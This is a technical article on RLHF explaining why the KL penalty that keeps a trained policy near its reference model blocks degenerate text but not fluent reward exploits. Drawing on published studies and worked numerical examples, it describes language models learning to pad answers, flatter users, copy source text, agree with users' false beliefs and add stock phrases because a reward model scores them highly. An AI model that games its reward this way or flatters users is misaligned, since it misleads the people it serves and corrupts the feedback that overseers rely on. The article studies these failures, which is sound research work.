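# Length, flattery and style: reward exploits that a penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution does not stop

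## How a model is trained on a learned reward, and what holds it near its starting point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Since the scores only approximate what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty works well against gibberish, but much less well against answers that are too long, too flattering, too sure of themselves or too heavily formatted.

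Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A plain answer is "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water." A more flattering one praises the question, tells the user that most home cooks never think to ask it, gives the same ten minutes and continues for four paragraphs. A third answer, "egg egg thorough minutes helpful indeed egg", is nonsense, but a faulty reward model happens to score it above both. The penalty measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was at the start, so it stops the nonsense but does little about the flattery. The starting model already writes friendly, padded prose fairly often, but it would almost never write the nonsense answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives both kinds of failure as examples of over-optimisation: verbose, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and rare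 tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

### From raw text to comparisons

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model only continues text, by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training of the kind described here, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

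Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of that change. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers. The best-known example of the full procedure is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained from the pretrained model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 training prompts.

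Demonstrations show a model what an acceptable answer looks like, but not which of two acceptable answers is better, so Ouyang and colleagues also collected comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons need converting into something that an algorithm can maximise, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. It gives every answer a score r and makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

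P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

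The reward model is the network that supplies these scores. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model of 6 billion parameters, replacing its final layer, which chooses words, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. For each pair in the data, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

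This procedure doesn't record why a judge preferred an answer. If two answers differ only in length and judges choose the longer one 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. This turns a mild and perhaps unconscious preference into a fixed bonus that an optimiser can collect on every prompt.

When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of a held-out group 70% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model this close to human agreement will probably reproduce the labelers' tastes along with their judgment, and it cannot separate the two.

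### The objective and its penalty

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model, called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each episode, the policy produces one answer to one prompt, and the reward model gives that answer one score. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment, on 31,000 prompts.

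With no restraint, this process would move the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest anywhere in the space of possible text, eggs included. The standard objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, and β is the weight of the penalty on it, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.04 in the standard runs of *A Long Way to Go*, so a divergence of ten units subtracts 0.4 points from the reward. The penalty dates from work done between 2017 and 2020, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. The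 objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential function of its reward.

In words, the KL divergence is the average, over the answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. As a formula, for a given prompt:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

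With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible answer. But a language model builds an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

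log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | earlier) / π_ref(y_t | earlier) )

where "earlier" stands for the prompt and the tokens already written. Training code therefore samples an answer from the policy, looks up the probability that each model gave to every token in it, and adds the differences of the logarithms. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference 0.3 adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. A token on which the two models agree adds nothing, and one that the policy has made less likely counts as a small credit.

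The direction of the comparison also matters. The average is taken over the policy's own answers, so the penalty is large where the policy often writes something that the reference model would rarely write. Answers that the policy has stopped writing barely affect the average. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that this is how the penalty keeps training on course, because repetitive, pathological text would probably have a high divergence from the starting model and so incur a large penalty even when it scores well. This follows from the formula, provided the starting model assigns such text a low probability.

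### Simpler ways to use the same scores

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning, and it can also exploit the reward model's errors. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes no parameters but still produces a new distribution over answers, so researchers can measure its KL divergence from the reference as they do for a trained policy.

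Best-of-n also has a built-in limit. An answer has only n chances of being drawn, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as before, and the divergence can never exceed log n, which is 2.8 nats for n = 16. If the reference model would write the string of eggs once in a billion answers, choosing among sixteen would produce it at most 16 times in a billion. The padded answer may well be among the sixteen, so selection can easily produce it.

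*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning diverged more from the starting model for the same progress, but the relation between the reward model's score and a better measure of quality was similar for both. This is some reason to check the reward model before the algorithm when looking for the source of a bad habit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. It still uses the reference model and β.

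### The starting point is a fine-tuned model

The penalty usually holds a policy near a supervised fine-tuned model, though it is often described, slightly inaccurately, as holding it near the pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues measured divergence from the fine-tuned model, not from raw GPT-3. Lambert gives the fine-tuned model as the usual choice, with an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as another option. The fine-tuned model is a more practical reference because a raw pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany, and a penalty tied to the raw model would partly discourage answering at all.

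Ouyang and colleagues added a separate term to the objective that rewarded the policy for giving high probability to samples of pretraining text. They did this to recover public benchmark scores that had dropped during RLHF. The term made little difference to which answers labelers preferred.

Even so, most of the reference model's habits of language come from pretraining. Several thousand demonstrations are little text compared with a large part of the web, and they mainly shift the model towards one kind of writing that it could already produce. Lambert quotes the paper *LIMA* for the strong view that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training selects a format. He rejects this view because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can now raise scores across a range of reasoning tests. But his objection is about capability rather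 than style. Apologies, compliments, numbered lists and sentences that begin "There is no doubt that" are all over the web, and a model needs no reinforcement learning to produce them.

The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model, however good or bad that reference is. If the demonstrations were wordy, the reference is wordy too, and the policy can stay that way without being penalized. If the reference is a checkpoint from an earlier round that had already learned to flatter, the next round can begin at that level of flattery with a divergence of zero.

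### When a higher reward is an exploit

Training is meant to raise the reward, so a rising reward is not by itself evidence that something has gone wrong. A feature of the answers is an exploit when it raises the reward without raising quality, as judged by someone or something outside the training loop. The obvious kind is degenerate text, which no fluent writer would produce. An in-distribution exploit is a feature of fluent text that is already common under the reference model.

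Outside judgments of quality are hard to get because human raters are slow and expensive, and they may share the tastes of the raters who supplied the training data. Many experiments therefore use a gold judge, a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and takes no direct part in the optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold judge is a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It generates the comparisons used to train smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the experimenters track the large model's score as a policy optimises a small one's. They find that performance grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the divergence K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. On this account, past a certain point, extra divergence does not improve quality unless there is also more data.

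A set-up like this shows clearly when a small reward model diverges from a large one, but not whether the large one is right. If the large model also scores long answers too highly, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve on both scores. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated human preferences in their own evaluation may have a length bias.

The suspect features are also sometimes what the user needs. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. Lambert goes further, arguing that style is part of an answer's value. His example is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and has them pick the one or two points they most want people to remember. The warmer reply is longer, but it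 is hard to call the extra text padding.

On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, which is a real improvement. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that it could give long, hedging answers to simple questions. An average reward would not distinguish these changes, so researchers have to isolate the feature they want to study. To isolate length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin.

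## 2017 to 2020: the penalty is added to stop degenerate text

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent receives rewards but is penalized for departing from a prior way of acting. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), presented at a machine learning conference in 2017, applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and again, on a larger scale, in 2020. All three projects produced near-nonsense when the penalty was weak or missing. Even with the penalty in place, they also produced fluent output that scored well for the wrong reasons.

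### Melodies with a hand-written reward

Jaques and colleagues started with a small network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in an excessively repeated run. To correct this, they wrote a reward based on a textbook's rules of composition. A melody earned points for staying in key, resolving its leaps and repeating motifs, and lost 100 points each time it repeated a note too often.

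They knew these rules did not fully describe good music, so they used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. They tried several weights and reported results for the equivalent of β = 0.5, because those melodies sounded best to them.

For comparison, they also trained a network on the rules alone. Under the original network, the rules-only network's notes had an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what one would expect from choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The three versions with a penalty stayed closer to the songs, and excessive repetition still fell almost to zero. Listeners preferred all three to the original network but never rated the rules-only network, so the probability figure is the only evidence that it had lost its musical training.

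### Happy text without a penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on the choices of hired labelers, who picked the best of four outputs. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive way, and the other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles.

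For the summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, having scaled the reward so that one point was one standard deviation across the starting model's outputs. For the continuations, they set a target divergence from the starting model, 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text, and let β vary. A controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the starting model, and lowered it when the policy was too close. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances.

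Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It kept the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In the continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They tested training without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the labelers. The policy learned to answer different prompts with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this kind of output a 99.97% probability of being positive. Rewarding variety directly, without holding the policy near natural language, produced a different kind of gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly tightly".

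After training with the penalty and 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the starting model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness.

### Summaries past the peak

The following year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts. It used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, with human-written summaries for the supervised stage and about 65,000 comparisons for the reward model. With β set to 0.05, the main runs ended 18 nats from the supervised starting point for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The paper kept two of the earlier reasons for the penalty, that it preserves variety and that it keeps the reward model's scores valid.

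They then tested how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before the scores became useless. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained policies with different values of β and had labelers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predicted and actual preferences moved in opposite directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later measured this relationship in more detail.

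Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. In one Reddit post, a 28-year-old man wrote that he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". The rest was a complaint about negative effects on fitness and a demand for a change of policy, with misspellings and triple question marks. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, an unpaid share of rent and a girlfriend's ex contain much the same complaint.

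The team limited summaries to 48 tokens. At that length, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, which makes a typical token around 180 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. At 14 nats, the factor is only 1.3.

By 2020, the evidence supported a fairly simple account of over-optimisation. A policy that is optimised too hard for reward produces text unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, where high scores mean little and the writing becomes incoherent. None of these teams stated this so generally, but it is the natural reading of their reasons for the penalty and of the 2020 curve. The account also suggests that a policy that stays close to normal text should avoid the worst errors of its reward model, which is hard to reconcile with several results from the same projects.

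### Fluent exploits with the penalty in place

In the earliest of these results, Jaques and colleagues had a network write molecules as strings of characters, and rewarded it for valid strings, ease of synthesis, resemblance to known drugs and a measure of how the molecule divides between water and an oily solvent. The network could exploit this reward by writing the one-letter molecule N or a long run of carbon atoms, "CCCCC...". They blocked both exploits by adding rules to the reward.

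With those rules and the penalty, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36% and the solvent score doubled, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The network was generating simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Jaques and colleagues explained that such molecules are more likely to be valid and score well on two of the measures, and that carbon was already highly probable under the original network. The penalty therefore did little to discourage it. The weight on drug-likeness in the reward was probably also part of the problem, and they suggested raising it.

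In a more alarming case, a bug reversed the sign of the reward in a training run for happy text while Ziegler and colleagues slept. They noted that this would usually produce incoherent output, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not affect whether anyone would want to read it.

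In the printed samples of happy text, the correctly trained policy mentions a smile in all six of its continuations for two of the three prompts. In one, a smiling police constable is "obviously pleased" to see his visitors. None of the starting model's six continuations mention a smile. The sample is small, and labelers had asked for happiness, so the smiles aren't clearly a failure. But adding a smile is an easy way to raise the score of almost any scene, and the result is still ordinary English.

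### Summaries that copy

The summarisation policies of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy. After training on 60,000 human labels, 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries were copied whole from the source. Nothing in the network's design favoured copying, but the starting model already did it occasionally. It opened 10% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, and training raised this to 78%. The trained policies almost never copied openings such as "hi" or "okay, so", but the starting model skipped these too, so the reward model may not be the reason.

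Policies that copied were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying policies made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones. Policies trained from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries copied far less (6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news), but only 11 of their 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of their 30 news summaries were accurate. Labelers were told to penalise false statements but had no instructions to penalise copying, so the reward may have reinforced copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

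That explanation leaves out how strongly labelers favoured the copied text. They chose the policy's summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked the article's first three sentences, copied without any model, even better than the policy's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying because this was quick and let them get through more work. Collecting labels during training made quality control harder, and the team did not catch the habit in time. When picking the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers less than half the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

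The 2020 project partly tested this suspicion. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, trained the labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries from one supervised model. They still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, but the researchers examined the cases where this preference was strongest and found the judgments reasonable. Of 20 human summaries from these cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information absent from the article.

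On Reddit, copied extracts had beaten human summaries 97% of the time in 2019 but did poorly in 2020. This makes the explanation that labelers took a shortcut more convincing for Reddit than for news, though the human summaries had also improved. The 2020 team removed summaries under 24 tokens, while the 2019 set included one that read, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

The larger of the 2020 policies also copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from. This may be due to closer supervision of the labelers or to the choice of starting model, which had also reduced copying in 2019.

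### Summaries that grow

The policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 learned to write longer summaries. The researchers had expected some trouble with length and kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, but the policies learned to write near the top of that range because labelers preferred it. When given news articles without further training, the larger policy also wrote longer summaries than its supervised counterpart, averaging 175 characters compared with 127.

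To separate length from quality, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary a labeler would choose, based on which models wrote the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero gives an estimate of how often each model would win if both summaries were equally long. The correction lowered the policies' win rate against human summaries by about 5 percentage points. The larger policy still won about 65% of the time, which implies roughly 70% before the correction. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

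Most of the improvement therefore survived. The correction might even be too large, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labelers saw the largest gains in coverage. But the reward model favored length more than people did. The team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked how often other people preferred the edited version and how often the reward model scored it higher. When the edit made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time (the paper's main text gives 63%). The gap between longer and shorter edits was roughly twice as large for the reward model as for people.

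Stock phrases could also raise a summary's score. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time. Around two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and in those posts the question is often a fair summary of what the writer wants. The larger reward model usually preferred the version without the question, but it made more errors on repetition, preferring a post's title written twice to the same title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

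Stiennon and colleagues treated length as a complication in judging summaries. They adjusted for it when comparing summaries but did not correct the reward. Their larger policy had learned to write longer summaries only 14 nats from the starting model, while its English was still coherent. It was 2023 before Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward could come from longer output.

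## What the penalty charges for: rare text is expensive, common text is cheap

The summarisation policies of 2019 and 2020 learned to copy and to write at length even though they were trained with the penalty. A few lines of algebra show why, and give the size of the penalty for a common habit and for a rare string.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, and build a new distribution by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential function of its reward:

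π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Putting this into the objective for any policy π cancels most of the terms and leaves

E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

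The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a divergence with a minus sign, so it is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The reweighted distribution is therefore the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this result as known from earlier work on control and mathematically the same as the proof behind variational inference, a standard method of approximate statistics, so it isn't specific to language models.

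For any two answers, Z drops out:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

If judges pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, its reward is 0.41 points higher, as calculated earlier. Suppose the reference model writes the two equally often. At β = 1, the best policy writes the longer one 60% of the time, matching the judges' rate. At β = 0.1, it writes the longer one 98% of the time. The policy can therefore greatly amplify a weak preference even when the reward model accurately reflects what the judges preferred.

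Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

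On this reading, the penalty changes which policy is best, as well as slowing the optimiser down. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The 2019 policy that answered every prompt with "These These These" had nearly reached that point. With the penalty, the best policy keeps the prior's relative probabilities among answers that score equally, which is how they explain why penalised models stay fluent and varied.

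They acknowledge that their argument takes the reward model as given. A correct Bayesian update on faulty evidence still produces the wrong posterior. If the evidence favours compliments, the posterior contains more compliments, all in good English.

### The price of a habit

Suppose a policy gives up every answer outside some class, such as answers that open with a compliment, and suppose the reference model's answers fall in that class with probability p. The cheapest way to do this leaves the relative probabilities inside the class alone, so that each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before. The logarithm of that factor is the same for every answer the policy now writes. The divergence is therefore

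ln(1/p) nats

and a policy that also changes its preferences within the class pays more. Korbak and colleagues mention a system that must never produce a curse word, which is a case of this kind. If 98% of the reference model's texts are free of cursing, the restriction costs ln(1/0.98), or 0.02 nats.

The table converts some probabilities into prices, and then into the points of reward that would exactly pay for them at β = 0.25.

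| How often the reference model writes such answers | Cost of writing nothing else (nats) | Reward that pays for it at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| One in 10 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| One in 100 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| e^−200 | 200 | 50 |

The penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity, so making a habit ten times rarer always adds 2.3 nats. The larger summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 nats from its starting point. That would be enough to confine a policy to a kind of summary that the starting model writes once in 1.2 million attempts. Training changes many things at once, so no single habit accounted for all 14 nats, but the figure shows how much a policy can change within an apparently modest divergence.

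A policy can also adopt several habits within that KL budget. If long answers, compliments, bullet points and expressions of certainty each occur independently in a tenth of the reference model's answers, a policy can adopt all four with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. If they tend to occur together, as padding and lists probably do, the divergence is smaller.

### A worked example: flattery and gibberish

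This example and its numbers are invented. For some prompt, the reference model writes plain answers 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time. It writes a particular string of gibberish with probability e^−200, roughly the probability of forty tokens that each have a 1 in 150 chance. The reward model gives plain answers 0, flattering answers 1 and the gibberish 10. The gibberish's ten-point lead over plain answers is an enormous error, because it means the reward model predicts that judges would prefer the gibberish to a plain answer more than 99.99% of the time.

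With β = 0.25, each point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e⁴, or 54.6. The weights before dividing by Z are:

- plain: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- flattering: 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46
- gibberish: e^−200 × e^40 = e^−160

Flattery therefore rises from 10% of answers to 86%, and the policy ends 1.6 nats from the reference model. The penalty subtracts 0.40 points, less than the 0.76-point gain in average reward. The gibberish has ten times the reward of flattery, but its weight is only e^−160, a number with 69 zeros after the decimal point. It would need a reward of about 50 to compete.

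Changing β moves the two exploits in quite different ways.

| β | Share of flattering answers | Share of gibberish | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | e^−190 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | e^−180 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | e^−162 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | e^−108 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | e^−18 | 2.3 |
| 0.04 | almost none | almost all | 200 |

Flattery rises steadily as soon as the penalty is relaxed, and no setting in the table keeps it at its original 10%. Gibberish stays negligible until β falls to about 0.046, then makes up almost all of the output. Someone who lowers β until the text turns to gibberish, then raises it a little, would stop where flattery is nearly universal. The text there reads well, and the divergence of 2.3 nats looks small.

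Best-of-n sampling gives a similar result. If each draw from the reference model has a 10% chance of being flattering, at least one of sixteen draws is flattering with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, and the reward model picks it. The gibberish appears among the sixteen with probability 16 × e^−200.

Researchers usually calculate the divergence of best-of-n from the original distribution with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. Stiennon and colleagues used it, as did many later papers, and most treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, but the formula grows without limit.

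The same is true of the flattery example. If the reward model gives all flattering answers the same score, the true divergence for n = 16 is 1.42 nats, and it can never exceed ln 10, or 2.3, which the formula passes at n = 27. Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is nearly right when each answer is so improbable that the same one hardly ever comes up twice among the n draws, as is normal for answers of any length. If no two answers have the same score either, the rest of the formula's 1.84 nats comes from choosing among answers of the same kind, mostly among plain ones in the cases where all sixteen draws are plain. Either way, a plot of quality against this formula can make a policy that has become uniformly flattering look as if it is still moving.

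### Doubling the length of an answer

Making answers longer adds even less to the penalty. In another invented example, the reference model stops after each token with a probability of 1/100, so its answers average 100 tokens. If that probability falls to 1/200 and nothing else changes, the average length doubles.

An answer of average length under the new policy contains one decision to stop and 199 decisions to go on. Stopping has become half as likely, which contributes ln(1/2), or −0.69 nats. Each decision to go on has become slightly likelier, by a factor of 0.995/0.99, and contributes 0.005 nats. The total is

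199 × 0.00504 − 0.693 = 0.31 nats

The penalty for this is 0.08 points of reward at β = 0.25, and 0.01 points at the 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs. A 60% preference for longer answers creates a bonus of 0.41 points, more than five times the larger penalty. The starting length hardly matters, since doubling 500 tokens to 1,000 in this way also adds about 0.31 nats of divergence.

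Larger increases in length add more divergence, roughly k − 1 − ln k nats for answers k times as long, or 0.9 nats for tripling and 6.7 for a tenfold increase. For large k, each extra multiple of the original length adds about one nat. So if the reward model adds a fixed bonus for every extra token, and the bonus for 100 tokens is larger than β, lengthening the answer always adds more reward than penalty. The penalised objective then has no best length, and answers grow until they reach the developers' limit. Real reward models probably stop rewarding extra length at some point, but until then a penalty on divergence does little to keep answers short.

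The example assumes that the reference model is about equally likely to stop at any point, but a real model's probability of stopping varies. After "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water", the model may be nearly certain to stop, so continuing would incur a large penalty. A policy can avoid this by choosing a longer kind of answer from the first sentence. Such answers are always available if the reference model's answers vary in length. Whatever the distribution of lengths, restricting a policy to the longer half of those answers incurs a penalty of at most 0.69 nats.

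### Which habits training amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They studied agreement with users' false beliefs, but their first three theorems apply to any measurable feature g of an answer, including its length. Their β is the inverse of the coefficient in the objective above, so the formulas here use 1/β where theirs use β.

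Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the average of g when the policy moves from the reference model to the optimum:

change in average g = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference model's own answers. If answers with more of the feature tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, the covariance is positive and the feature grows. Nothing else about the feature enters the formula, including whether anyone wants more of it.

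For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Corollary 2 simplifies this to

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's share under the reference model, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. In the flattery example, p(1 − p) is 0.09, m₁ is 54.6, m₀ is 1 and Z is 6.36. The change comes to 0.76, which takes flattery from 10% to 86%, as before.

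When p is zero, the change is zero, so optimisation under the penalty can't amplify a behaviour that the reference model never shows, however highly the reward model scores it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if a model gives its answer such high probability that the user's opinion doesn't affect it, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the amplification almost disappears.

A small p protects only while the reward multiplier is moderate, because a language model gives almost every string a probability above zero. At β = 0.25, a one-point bonus raises a behaviour from one answer in a million to about 55 in a million. At β = 0.04, the same bonus multiplies the odds by e^25, or about 72 billion, and the optimal policy almost always produces that behaviour. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny in both cases, but in the second case m₁ is large enough to outweigh it.

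Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where β is large. The exponential is then nearly a straight line, and the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the reward tilt. The tilt is the average reward of answers that have the feature minus the average reward of those that lack it. Anyone with a reward model and a set of answers can measure it without training anything. Shapira and colleagues measured it for agreement and found that its sign predicted which way behaviour moved under best-of-n. In the flattery example, the approximation gives a rise of 9 percentage points at β = 1, where the true rise is 13. At β = 0.25 it still gets the direction right, but gives a rise of 36 points where the true rise is 76.

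Under stronger optimisation, average scores can even be a wrong guide to whether agreement grows or shrinks. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers always score 1, while answers that correct the user usually score 0 but very occasionally score much more. Suppose one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. The average correction then scores only 0.05, and at β = 1 agreement grows. At β = 0.5, where the penalty is weaker, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate the exponential average, and agreement shrinks. Conversely, a few very high scores for agreement can make it grow even when corrections score higher on average. Other researchers have studied the extreme case, in which a reward model's errors have heavy tails.

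Theorem 3 is the best-of-n counterpart of Theorem 1, which covers the penalised objective. Picking the highest-scoring of N draws multiplies an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, those at the 90th percentile become 3.3 times as likely, and those at the median become about 2,000 times less likely. A feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among answers that score near the top. The theorem describes the sampling procedure exactly and does not assume that any training has converged.

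### Real training falls short of the optimum

Theorems 1 and 2 describe a policy that no training run quite reaches. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that can take any distribution. Real networks have limited capacity, and developers stop training when the results look good or they run out of money.

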